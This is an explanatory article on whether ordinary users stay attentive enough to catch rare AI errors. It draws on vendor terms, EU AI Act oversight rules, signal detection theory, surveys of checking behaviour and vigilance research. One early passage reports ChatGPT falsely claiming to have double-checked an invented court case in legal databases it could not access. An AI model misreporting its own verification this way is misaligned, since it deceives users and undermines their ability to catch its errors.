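# Can ordinary users stay attentive enough to catch rare AI errors?

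## The claim that users will catch AI mistakes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot answer questions, draft documents, write software and increasingly take actions on a user's behalf. Some of what they produce is wrong. Developers work to reduce errors, but companies and lawmakers also rely on the assumption that users will read the output and correct any remaining errors before they do damage.

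Psychologists have long doubted that people are good at watching for rare events. They have studied the problem since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with airport baggage screeners and radiologists. Other researchers have studied how pilots and plant operators supervise machines that nearly always work. AI assistants raise both problems, since the better the assistant, the rarer its errors. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, gave the pessimistic view in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*: "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error."

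### Where companies and lawmakers rely on it

The most familiar form of the claim is the small notice beside the chat box that AI can make mistakes. In 2023 ChatGPT's version warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Simon Willison, a software developer, called that a "massive understatement" on his blog, because the model would also invent details to support an earlier error. In his example, ChatGPT's output stated that it had double-checked a nonexistent court case and that the case was in legal databases, though ChatGPT had no access to those databases. OpenAI's advice has since grown longer. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and advises users to treat its output as a first draft and to verify quotes, data and references.

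Companies turn this advice into an obligation in their terms of use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) states that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and that they rely on it at their own risk. The company's *Business Terms* makes business customers "solely responsible" for the same evaluation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) goes further, telling users not to rely on any output, or on any action its assistant Claude takes, "without independently confirming" its accuracy. It also warns that wrong answers may look right because they are detailed, which helps explain why they are hard to check. A user who followed Anthropic's instruction literally would have to check every answer elsewhere, so the assistant would save them little work.

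To the extent the law allows, both companies also cap what they will pay for an error that gets through at $100 or the user's recent payments (twelve months' worth at OpenAI, six at Anthropic), whichever is greater. Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" while selling it to corporations. *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (TechBriefly, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise this "legacy language" after criticism in April 2026. As contracts, these terms leave most of the cost of a missed error with the user, but experiments are needed to show whether warnings change what users do.

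The European Union has written a more demanding version into law. Its AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medicine, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must be able to interpret the output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately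 verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

None of this is binding yet. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU set these later dates in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

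Much will depend on how regulators test whether oversight is effective. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether anyone presses it in time. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, object that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's judgement. They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assess historical intensive-care cases. When the AI's predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than they did with no AI. These participants were already looking at the case in question, and the experiment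 does not show how they would have done if misleading predictions had appeared once in a thousand patients.

### Who ordinary users are

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This duty falls on "deployers". The legal definition of that term, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity", so the scheme does not cover a person asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form.

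Ordinary users are people who use AI to get something else done, such as a student writing an essay, an office worker preparing a report, or a programmer trying to finish a feature by Friday. A baggage screener, by contrast, is trained to recognize threats and works shifts in which searching for them is her whole job, and her employer tests how many she finds. Ordinary users have no training in spotting AI errors, and they check at odd moments, if at all, while thinking mostly about their own task. Nobody counts the errors they miss, so they can't know how good they are at catching them.

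Users have some advantages in catching AI mistakes. They know what they asked for, often know the subject, and can usually stop to look something up. Still, much of the best evidence on rare targets comes from trained searchers, and it would be surprising if untrained, distracted users did better where those searchers fail. The general pattern probably carries over to AI users, but the exact percentages may not, because reading a paragraph is a different task from scanning an X-ray.

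Employees who review AI output for a living fall somewhere between the two, and their industries have begun to worry about them. American Banker reported on a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, making it the most common answer.

### Five premises

The claim that users will catch AI mistakes bundles together five premises:

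1. The user checks the output, instead of pasting it in or acting on it straight away.
2. The user stays attentive while checking, in the fortieth minute as in the first.
3. The user notices an error even though errors are rare.
4. The user keeps checking a system that is usually right.
5. The user recognises the error as an error and corrects it.

Users may miss AI mistakes for several separate reasons. Their attention may fade over a long session, even when there are many errors to find. When errors are rare, users may miss them even if they are fresh and trying hard. After months of correct answers, they may decide to stop checking, which can be a sensible choice. And they may read a wrong dose or a false date without knowing enough to object.

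To catch an AI error, a user must check the output, notice the error and correct it. Tiredness and the rarity of errors make users less likely to notice one, while an AI's good track record mainly makes them less likely to check. The probabilities of the three steps multiply, so if users had a 70% chance of completing each step once they reached it, they would catch about 34% of errors.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

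The standard terms for describing whether people notice something come from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens. For example, a woman in the shower who is waiting for a parcel thinks she hears the doorbell over the noise of the water. If it rang, going to the door is a hit and staying in the shower is a miss. If it didn't ring, going to the door is a false alarm and staying in the shower is a correct rejection.

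Her sensitivity is how well she can tell the bell from the water, regardless of how ready she is to run downstairs. A louder bell would raise it. Her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she goes. If the parcel contains medicine, she will go at the faintest hint and make some needless trips, but for socks she will wait until she is sure and miss some deliveries. Changing the criterion only trades misses against false alarms, whereas better sensitivity can reduce both.

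Researchers write sensitivity as d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a higher c means she demands more evidence. Suppose she responds to 84% of real rings and to 16% of the moments when she hears only water. The z values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. On another day she responds to 50% of rings and 2% of the water-only moments. The z values are now 0 and about −2, so d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1. She misses half the rings instead of 16%, even though her hearing is as good as before.

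For a person checking AI output, the signal to detect is an error. A miss means accepting an error as correct, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct output as wrong. Problems with sensitivity and criterion need different remedies. Lessons in the subject, or a tool that looks up sources, may help a user with low sensitivity, who cannot tell a false statement from a true one. They will do less for a user whose criterion has shifted, who could tell the difference but has stopped suspecting errors. False alarms also matter, because a user who rejected every answer would catch every error but get no use out of the assistant.

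### How often AI answers are wrong

Error prevalence is the share of AI outputs that are wrong in a way that matters. The most useful public figures come from OpenAI, which has measured it under conditions close to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers the GPT-5 models of August 2025, reports at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from the version that reasons before answering, 11.6% from the faster version, and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o. In a later OpenAI test, using prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking made a major error in 5.8% of responses, and 0.8% of its individual claims were wrong, according to the news site Aigazine. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 7.3% on this later test, compared with 4.8% on the earlier one, so results from the two tests are not directly comparable.

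Models have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in ChatGPT in August 2026 had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors still for the company's September model. OpenAI ran these newer tests on prompts that tend to cause errors, and warns that the rates do not describe everyday use. A reasonable guess is that a few in a hundred responses from the leading assistants in late 2026 contain a major error, with more on difficult subjects.

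Whether AI errors are rare depends on whether they are measured per response or per claim. About one in 17 GPT-5.2 Thinking responses had a major error, but a user checking every claim would have gone through about 125 for each wrong one.

Error prevalence is easily confused with the rate at which a model guesses when it does not know the answer, which is much higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%. A hypothetical model might answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, guess wrongly on three and abstain on two. It would have guessed on three of the five questions it could not answer, or 60%, but a user would see a wrong answer only 3% of the time.

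### Catch rate and residual errors

The catch rate is the share of AI errors that the user notices and stops. Residual errors are those that remain after the user's check. Residual errors can fall even when the catch rate falls.

Suppose an AI system gives a user 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong. She checks 40% of the answers and catches half the errors in those she checks. On average, she catches 2 errors and misses 8, a catch rate of 20%. The developer then improves the system so that only 2 answers in 1,000 are wrong. Because she sees fewer mistakes, the user now checks only 10% of the answers. Still catching half the errors in those she checks, she catches an average of 0.1 errors per 1,000 answers and misses 1.9, a catch rate of 5%. Her checking now does almost nothing to protect her, but far fewer errors get past her than before, entirely because the system is better.

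If p is the error prevalence and k is the catch rate, the residual errors per answer are p(1 − k). For a user who catches 20% of errors, any cut in prevalence of more than a fifth means fewer errors get through, even if she stops checking completely. A careful checker can end up worse off. Suppose she checks every answer and catches 90% of the errors, so 1 of the original 10 gets through. If the improved system makes only 2 errors, but this leads her to check just 40% of its answers, she catches 0.72 errors on average and misses 1.28, which is more than before.

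The number of questions also matters. If the first user asks the improved system five times as many questions, she again faces 10 wrong answers, catches 0.5 on average and misses 9.5, up from 8 before the improvement. This arithmetic also assumes that all errors are equally serious and that she chooses which answers to check at random. A user who checks one answer in ten, but makes sure it is the one about medicines or money, may be much safer than these averages suggest.

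## How often users check AI answers, and when checking pays

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, and most say they check for them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The researchers work for Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertising. Their sample matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. In the survey, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

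The researchers also asked, in an open question, whether people check the results, and why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least some of the time, but only 13% said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, though more may do so, since many replied with little more than "yes". The 75% is more likely to be too high than too low, because the question came after others about AI mistakes, when people may have felt careless admitting they don't check, and because "checking" could mean anything from a web search to a read-through for tone.

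Eleven percent of respondents said they check when an answer looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may not check an answer whose only mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and 4 of those look odd while the other 6 read as smoothly as the correct ones. A user who investigates only the odd ones will catch at most 4 errors, however thorough she is. She may also wrongly trust her method, because every error she has found looked odd.

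### How often people open the sources

Many AI answers now link to their sources. Opening a link is one of the easiest ways to check an answer, and it leaves a record that researchers can compare with how often people say they check.

People say they check AI answers fairly often. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in six countries. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never.

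Browsing records give a much lower figure. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 US adults who agreed to let the Pew Research Center track their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the ordinary results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. If a third of users clicked even one time in ten, the figure would be above 3%. Users had plenty of links to click, since 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, according to the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

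The 1% figure leaves out some checking, because the researchers counted only clicks on the first three links in each summary, and a doubtful user might have clicked an ordinary search result instead. But people clicked ordinary results less often when a summary was present (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% compared with 16%). Both differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between users, though this kind of study cannot prove that the summaries caused them.

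Users of chatbots rarely open sources either. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 409,000 ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link in those ten months. In many sessions, though, users had no links to open because ChatGPT had not searched the web, and some tasks, such as shortening an email, have no source to consult.

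Watching people who are trying to judge an answer's accuracy would be more telling. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students opened few of the references. They used ChatGPT's most, with a click rate of about 12% and a rate of about 22% for hovering over a reference to see a preview. Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, but unlike ordinary users, they had been told to assess accuracy.

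When users do click through to sources, many seem to do so because they like the answer and want to read further, rather than to check it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through to the sources, against 20% of those who distrusted them, according to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) shows a similar pattern in logs from AI tools that find and summarise scientific papers. Users clicked links at a rate of 5.5% in reports that a language model had rated as high quality, and 3.8% in those it had rated as low. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, we would expect those who distrusted the answers and those who read poor reports to click more.

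Most users appear to check AI output against another source some of the time, but not for most answers. Nobody has a good count of all the checks users make, because some happen on another device and some in the user's head.

### Checking at work

People have more reason to check when a mistake could embarrass them in front of a client. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 uses and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. This is a broad measure of checking, because it includes activities such as working out a better prompt. Among the 319 participants, 114 mentioned comparing output with outside sources and 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited.

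For each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that participants reported critical thinking roughly halved (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). The odds rose by about a third for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output. These are correlations between self-reports, and a worker may be confident in the AI because the task is easy and needs little thought.

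Lee and colleagues asked participants what had kept them from thinking critically. In response, 83 described trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job. Trouble inspecting the answer was a barrier for 58, often because they did not know the subject. People who don't know the subject may get the most help from an AI system, but they are poorly placed to correct it. Eleven participants said that checking was not their job, including one who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team.

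In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) examined that last attitude in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's brief, one by advertising 24-hour opening and the other by offering free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check would do and that the posts could go straight to the client.

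Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on what Le and Kunz call AI complacency, a tendency to knowingly leave AI output unchecked. Those who scored higher were more likely to approve the two false posts, but no more likely to approve the two accurate ones. The effect was modest. By increasing complacency, each one-point drop in felt accountability on a seven-point scale raised the odds of approving the false opening hours by about 17%. Accountability had no significant direct effect on approval. The analysis relies on how accountable people said they felt, which may partly reflect how conscientious they already were, so the random assignment makes the evidence of cause look stronger than it is.

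The later experiments suggest when accountability matters. In a task about a customer's refund, feeling unaccountable clearly increased complacency only when the procedure was complicated and the participant had other urgent work. In a task about scheduling clinic appointments, more complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output if they believed they were working in a team, but not if they believed they were working alone. This may be because team members expect someone else to catch the problem.

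The last experiment, about a warranty claim, compared two ways of judging employees. Among participants whom the company would judge on following its procedures, those who were more complacent were more likely to accept the AI's mistaken letter. Le and Kunz found no such link among participants whom it would judge on results. If an employer only requires staff to tick a box marked "reviewed", they may therefore often tick it without doing much review.

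### When a check pays

Users who skip a check are not always being careless. Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that the task did not matter much, that they trusted the AI, or that they were using it to save time. All of these can be good reasons, and a simple rule combines them. A check pays when

e × d × L > k

Here e is the chance that the answer contains an error that matters, and d is the chance that the check finds it in time to put it right. L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of checking. (In the formula for residual errors, k stood for the catch rate.)

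The rule comes from comparing expected losses with and without checking. A user who does not check loses e × L on average. A user who checks always spends k and still loses an average of e × (1 − d) × L from errors that the check misses. Checking therefore reduces the average loss from errors by e × d × L, so it is worthwhile only if k is less than that.

Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of all errors, and a mistake would cost $200. The check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 = $1.00 on average. If it takes three minutes and the user values her time at $30 an hour, it costs $1.50, so she should skip it. If the mistake would cost $2,000, the same check saves $10 on average, so she should do it. The table gives the longest check worth doing at other error rates and losses, with the same catch rate and hourly value.

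| Chance of error | Loss of $20 | Loss of $200 | Loss of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1% | 12 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 1 second | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |

As AI improves, users move down the table, and fewer checks are worth making. Even a perfectly rational user will then let errors through, which is a problem for anyone relying on users to catch them. For example, suppose 1,000 answers contain ten errors, each of which would lose the user $200. Checking every answer for three minutes would take 50 hours, worth $1,500 at $30 an hour. If the checks caught half the errors, they would prevent only $1,000 in losses, so the user does better to skip them and accept all ten errors.

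A quick check can be worthwhile even when a thorough one is not. Taking ten seconds to see whether a total is roughly the right size might catch only a fifth of errors. But with a 1% chance of error and $200 at stake, that check would save 40 cents on average and cost about 8 cents of the user's time. For many everyday answers, a brief look at the most important figure or name is the sensible choice.

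False alarms reduce the benefit of checking. If a user wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, and each rejection costs her $10 in wasted work, she loses an average of about 20 cents per answer, a fifth of the $1.00 benefit in the first example.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule works well for a person who bears the whole loss, as when she plans her own holiday, but much AI output goes to someone else. For example, a freelance writer's mistake might cost a client $2,000, of which the writer would bear only $200 through lost business. The three-minute check is worth $10 to the two of them together but only $1.00 to the writer. Her time costs $1.50, so she skips the check, and the client carries most of the risk. Accountability can correct this by making the writer bear more of the loss. The instruction to justify decisions to a manager in Le and Kunz's experiments may have worked partly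 in this way.

Users also rarely know the chance of error. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for this information, including which categories of answer are more reliable. OpenAI's published averages help a little, but they mix easy questions with hard ones, and a user needs the figure for her own question. With $200 at stake, a 0.1% chance of error justifies only a 12-second check, while a 5% chance justifies a 10-minute one.

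Experience is a poor guide too, because users learn only about the errors that someone discovers. Suppose a user checks 100 answers and finds nothing wrong. If her checks normally turned up an error in 3% of answers, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 100. She can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate at which she finds errors is below 3%. Since her checks find half of all errors, the true rate could be as high as 6%. In the $200 example, a three-minute check pays once the error rate exceeds 1.5%, so she cannot tell from 100 clean checks whether to stop. Besides catching errors, checking has some value for estimating the error rate, and the rule for a single answer ignores that value.

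Some checks take as much work as doing the task. To find out whether an AI summary of a long contract has left out an important clause, a user may have to read the contract, which is what she wanted to avoid. Otherwise, she must either trust the summary or do without one. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", which is true for tasks like this one. Other answers take far less time to check than to produce. Finding a suitable train connection across three countries may take an hour, and confirming on the operators' websites that it exists may take a minute.

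Few people do this arithmetic, even roughly. Nosrati and Motaghi (2025) propose in *The AI Complacency Model* that users who see an AI system as reliable switch from careful reading to quick rules of thumb, depending on their knowledge, mental capacity and time. Their model is theoretical, but it fits the reasons people give in surveys. The rule describes what users would gain from checking, but they may check much more or much less than it justifies.

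### When skipping the check is a failure

Some evidence suggests that users try to focus their checks on the answers that matter most. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 of the 319 workers said that the possible consequences of a mistake had made them think harder. One, a pharmacist preparing professional records, feared suspension. Shi and colleagues found that people using ChatGPT while browsing software or academic sites followed links in about 13% of sessions, more than twice the average. But the rate was among the lowest for people browsing reference sites, where one might expect facts to matter.

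Users may also check less when work looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced work such as documents or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have tested the work outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see it. But a polished appearance is a bad reason to skip checking, since an AI system can also format wrong answers neatly.

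Not checking is sensible when little is at stake, as with ideas for a birthday party. It is also sensible when the user will notice a mistake before it does harm, as when a spreadsheet formula returns an error message, or when the only available check is too weak or too slow to be worth making. It is a failure when the loss is large and a quick check would probably have prevented it. Le and Kunz mention two lawyers who were fined for submitting court citations that an AI system had invented. Looking up an invented case takes perhaps a minute and will almost certainly show that it does not exist. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, that minute costs $5. If there is a 1% chance that the citation is false and the loss would be $5,000, the check saves about $50 on average.

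In other cases, the user sensibly chooses not to check, and whoever relied on her to check is responsible for the errors she misses. A sales representative with a daily quota, for example, has little reason to study each AI-written message. If her employer has promised customers that a person reviews every message, it needs to give her time to do so or stop making the promise.

A check that isn't worthwhile for a single user can be worthwhile for the developer. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant the same question and get the same answer, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and would lose each of them $200 if it is. Each user is right to skip a three-minute check that costs $1.50 and saves $1.00 on average. If the developer did the check once, it would cost the same $1.50 but protect all 1,000 users, saving them $1,000 on average.

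## How attention declines during long monitoring

A user who decides an AI's answer is worth checking still has to pay attention while she checks it. Checking one answer takes a minute or two, but reviewing AI-written replies to customers all afternoon requires hours of attention, and people tend to get worse at such work the longer they do it.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. Psychologists call the decline in detection as monitoring continues the vigilance decrement. To measure it, researchers keep the targets equally common and equally hard to see throughout a session, and compare how many targets people detect early and late.

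Fatigue is a more general condition than the vigilance decrement. Someone who slept badly may do poorly at many tasks from the first minute, whereas the decrement can appear within minutes in rested people. Boredom is a feeling that may help cause the decrement, but a bored person can still catch every target. The rarity of targets has a separate effect that does not depend on time. If a person misses 30% of rare targets in both her first and last five minutes, their rarity may be the cause, but she shows no vigilance decrement.

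### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines. They were trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

*Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a simple imitation of the job that Mackworth built. Participants watched a clock face with no marks on it. Once a second, a black pointer moved 0.3 inches around the edge. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key when it did. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a target. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

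Mackworth published the results in 1948. Detection fell most sharply between the first half-hour and the second. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, puts this drop at about 10%, with a more gradual decline over the remaining 90 minutes. An operator who detected 80 out of 100 blips in the first half-hour would detect roughly 70 out of 100 in the second. She would still detect most of them, but the loss is serious when the blips are submarines.

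Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder, so they had not simply become too tired to see the pointer. Another group also watched a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Feedback on their performance did help participants, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field.

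Later experiments found a similar pattern. A 1974 review cited by See found that the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Detection can decline faster in more demanding tasks. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe one in which participants watch a stream of images and respond to the one in ten that stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest (1.12 seconds instead of 0.8). Detection declines within three minutes. These are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the same smooth curve. A rule that reviewers must stop after 20 minutes would therefore stop some people too late and others too early.

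### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

A person may detect fewer targets because her sensitivity has fallen or because her criterion has become stricter. False alarms help distinguish the two causes, because they tend to rise when sensitivity falls but fall along with hits when the criterion becomes stricter.

Early experiments disagreed about how attention declines. In the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that participants became stricter about reporting a signal but no less sensitive to it. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that participants did become less sensitive when watching a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses.

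In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He distinguished tasks that present everything needed for the judgement at once from those in which the observer must compare each event with a remembered standard. In one experiment, participants listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in a few of them. Others heard a series of tones and had to detect the few that were slightly louder than normal, which meant remembering the normal loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if participants became less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity declined only among those who had to remember the normal loudness and heard the tones at the faster rate. In a second experiment, with fast flashing lights, sensitivity again declined only when participants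 had to compare the lights with a remembered standard.

If this result carries over to AI output, how a person checks may matter as much as how long she spends checking. Someone who reads a contract and then judges a series of AI-written statements about it from memory is doing something like the louder-tone task. If she keeps the contract open beside the statements, she has much less to remember.

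Parasuraman's conditions may be too narrow, though. In 1995 Judi See and her colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale. It fell even in slow tasks that involved simple sights or sounds and put no load on memory, although only seven conditions tested such tasks.

Some of these losses may not be real, because people in vigilance experiments make so few false alarms. Suppose a participant begins with an 84% hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives a d′ of about 4.1. Her criterion then becomes stricter by half a standard deviation, with no change in sensitivity. Her hit rate falls to 69% and her false-alarm rate to about 1 in 6,000. If each half of the session has only 500 non-targets, the researcher may well record no false alarms in either half. He must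 then replace the zero false-alarm rate with the same small number both times, and d′ will appear to fall by 0.5.

Klein and Feltmate recount that Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by making false alarms more likely. Participants read a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included the names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets than the names of everyday objects. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to targets and these lures, they found that participants had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

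Participants may also miss a target because their attention is elsewhere. Researchers can detect such lapses by varying how obvious the targets are. A person who has lost sensitivity will mostly miss faint targets, but a person whose attention lapses will miss obvious ones too. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Other researchers applied it to a larger dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and found lapses instead. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new experiment in which McCarley and colleagues found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity.

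Klein and Feltmate caution against concluding that sensitivity never declines, but the evidence for the other two changes is now stronger. This is fairly good news for people who check AI output, because a reviewer who passes a wrong date in her third hour could probably still have recognised the error if she had been paying attention and had suspected one.

The stricter criterion may be a reasonable adjustment. Participants often begin by expecting more targets than there are, perhaps because the practice session was full of them, and respond less readily as they learn the true rate. This would explain the stricter criterion, but not why attention lapses. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

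### Why attention lapses

For many years, the leading theory of why attention declines was that monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. In 2014, See wrote that this theory had the broadest support. It fits the finding that detection often declines faster when the task is harder or the observer is short of sleep.

People find long monitoring mentally demanding, which fits the view that attention declines because monitoring takes effort, not because people become mindless. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues had 64 students act as quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds the students saw a picture of a part, and one part in 20 was damaged. Half pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good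 part and held back for damaged ones, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. Both groups rated the mental workload almost identically, though the second group should have found the work easier if mindlessness caused the decline. Their ratings were near the top of the scale and far above those that other students gave to sorting cards. Both groups also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters.

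These ratings show that monitoring is hard work, but not that it depletes a mental resource. Paying attention to a dull task may be tiring because people would rather think about something else. Nor has anyone established what the resource is. Glucose is one candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite findings that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention.

Other psychologists think that monitoring gives people too little to do, so they get bored and their minds wander. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. They had 310 students watch digits on a screen for ten minutes and press a key for every digit except 3. From time to time, the program asked the students how focused they were. Between the first and last thirds of the task, accuracy fell by about 7%, and mind wandering rose from 1.4 to 1.8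 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to have larger drops in accuracy (a correlation of about −0.48). But the average student was still mostly on task at the end, and a correlation cannot show whether mind wandering caused the errors or whether students who were doing badly gave up and let their minds wander.

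Neither theory explains all the results. More demanding tasks sometimes make the decline worse and sometimes improve performance. One experiment found a decline when the mental load was low or high but not when it was moderate, though a later experiment did not replicate this result.

In 2015, Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise theory in which mental resources stay constant, but the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task. This would explain why people find monitoring tiring and why they daydream. The evidence is still limited. One study found that people whose control declined more also tended to have a larger decline in detection, but the relationship was weak, and another study found no decline in control. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why control would weaken if mental resources stay constant.

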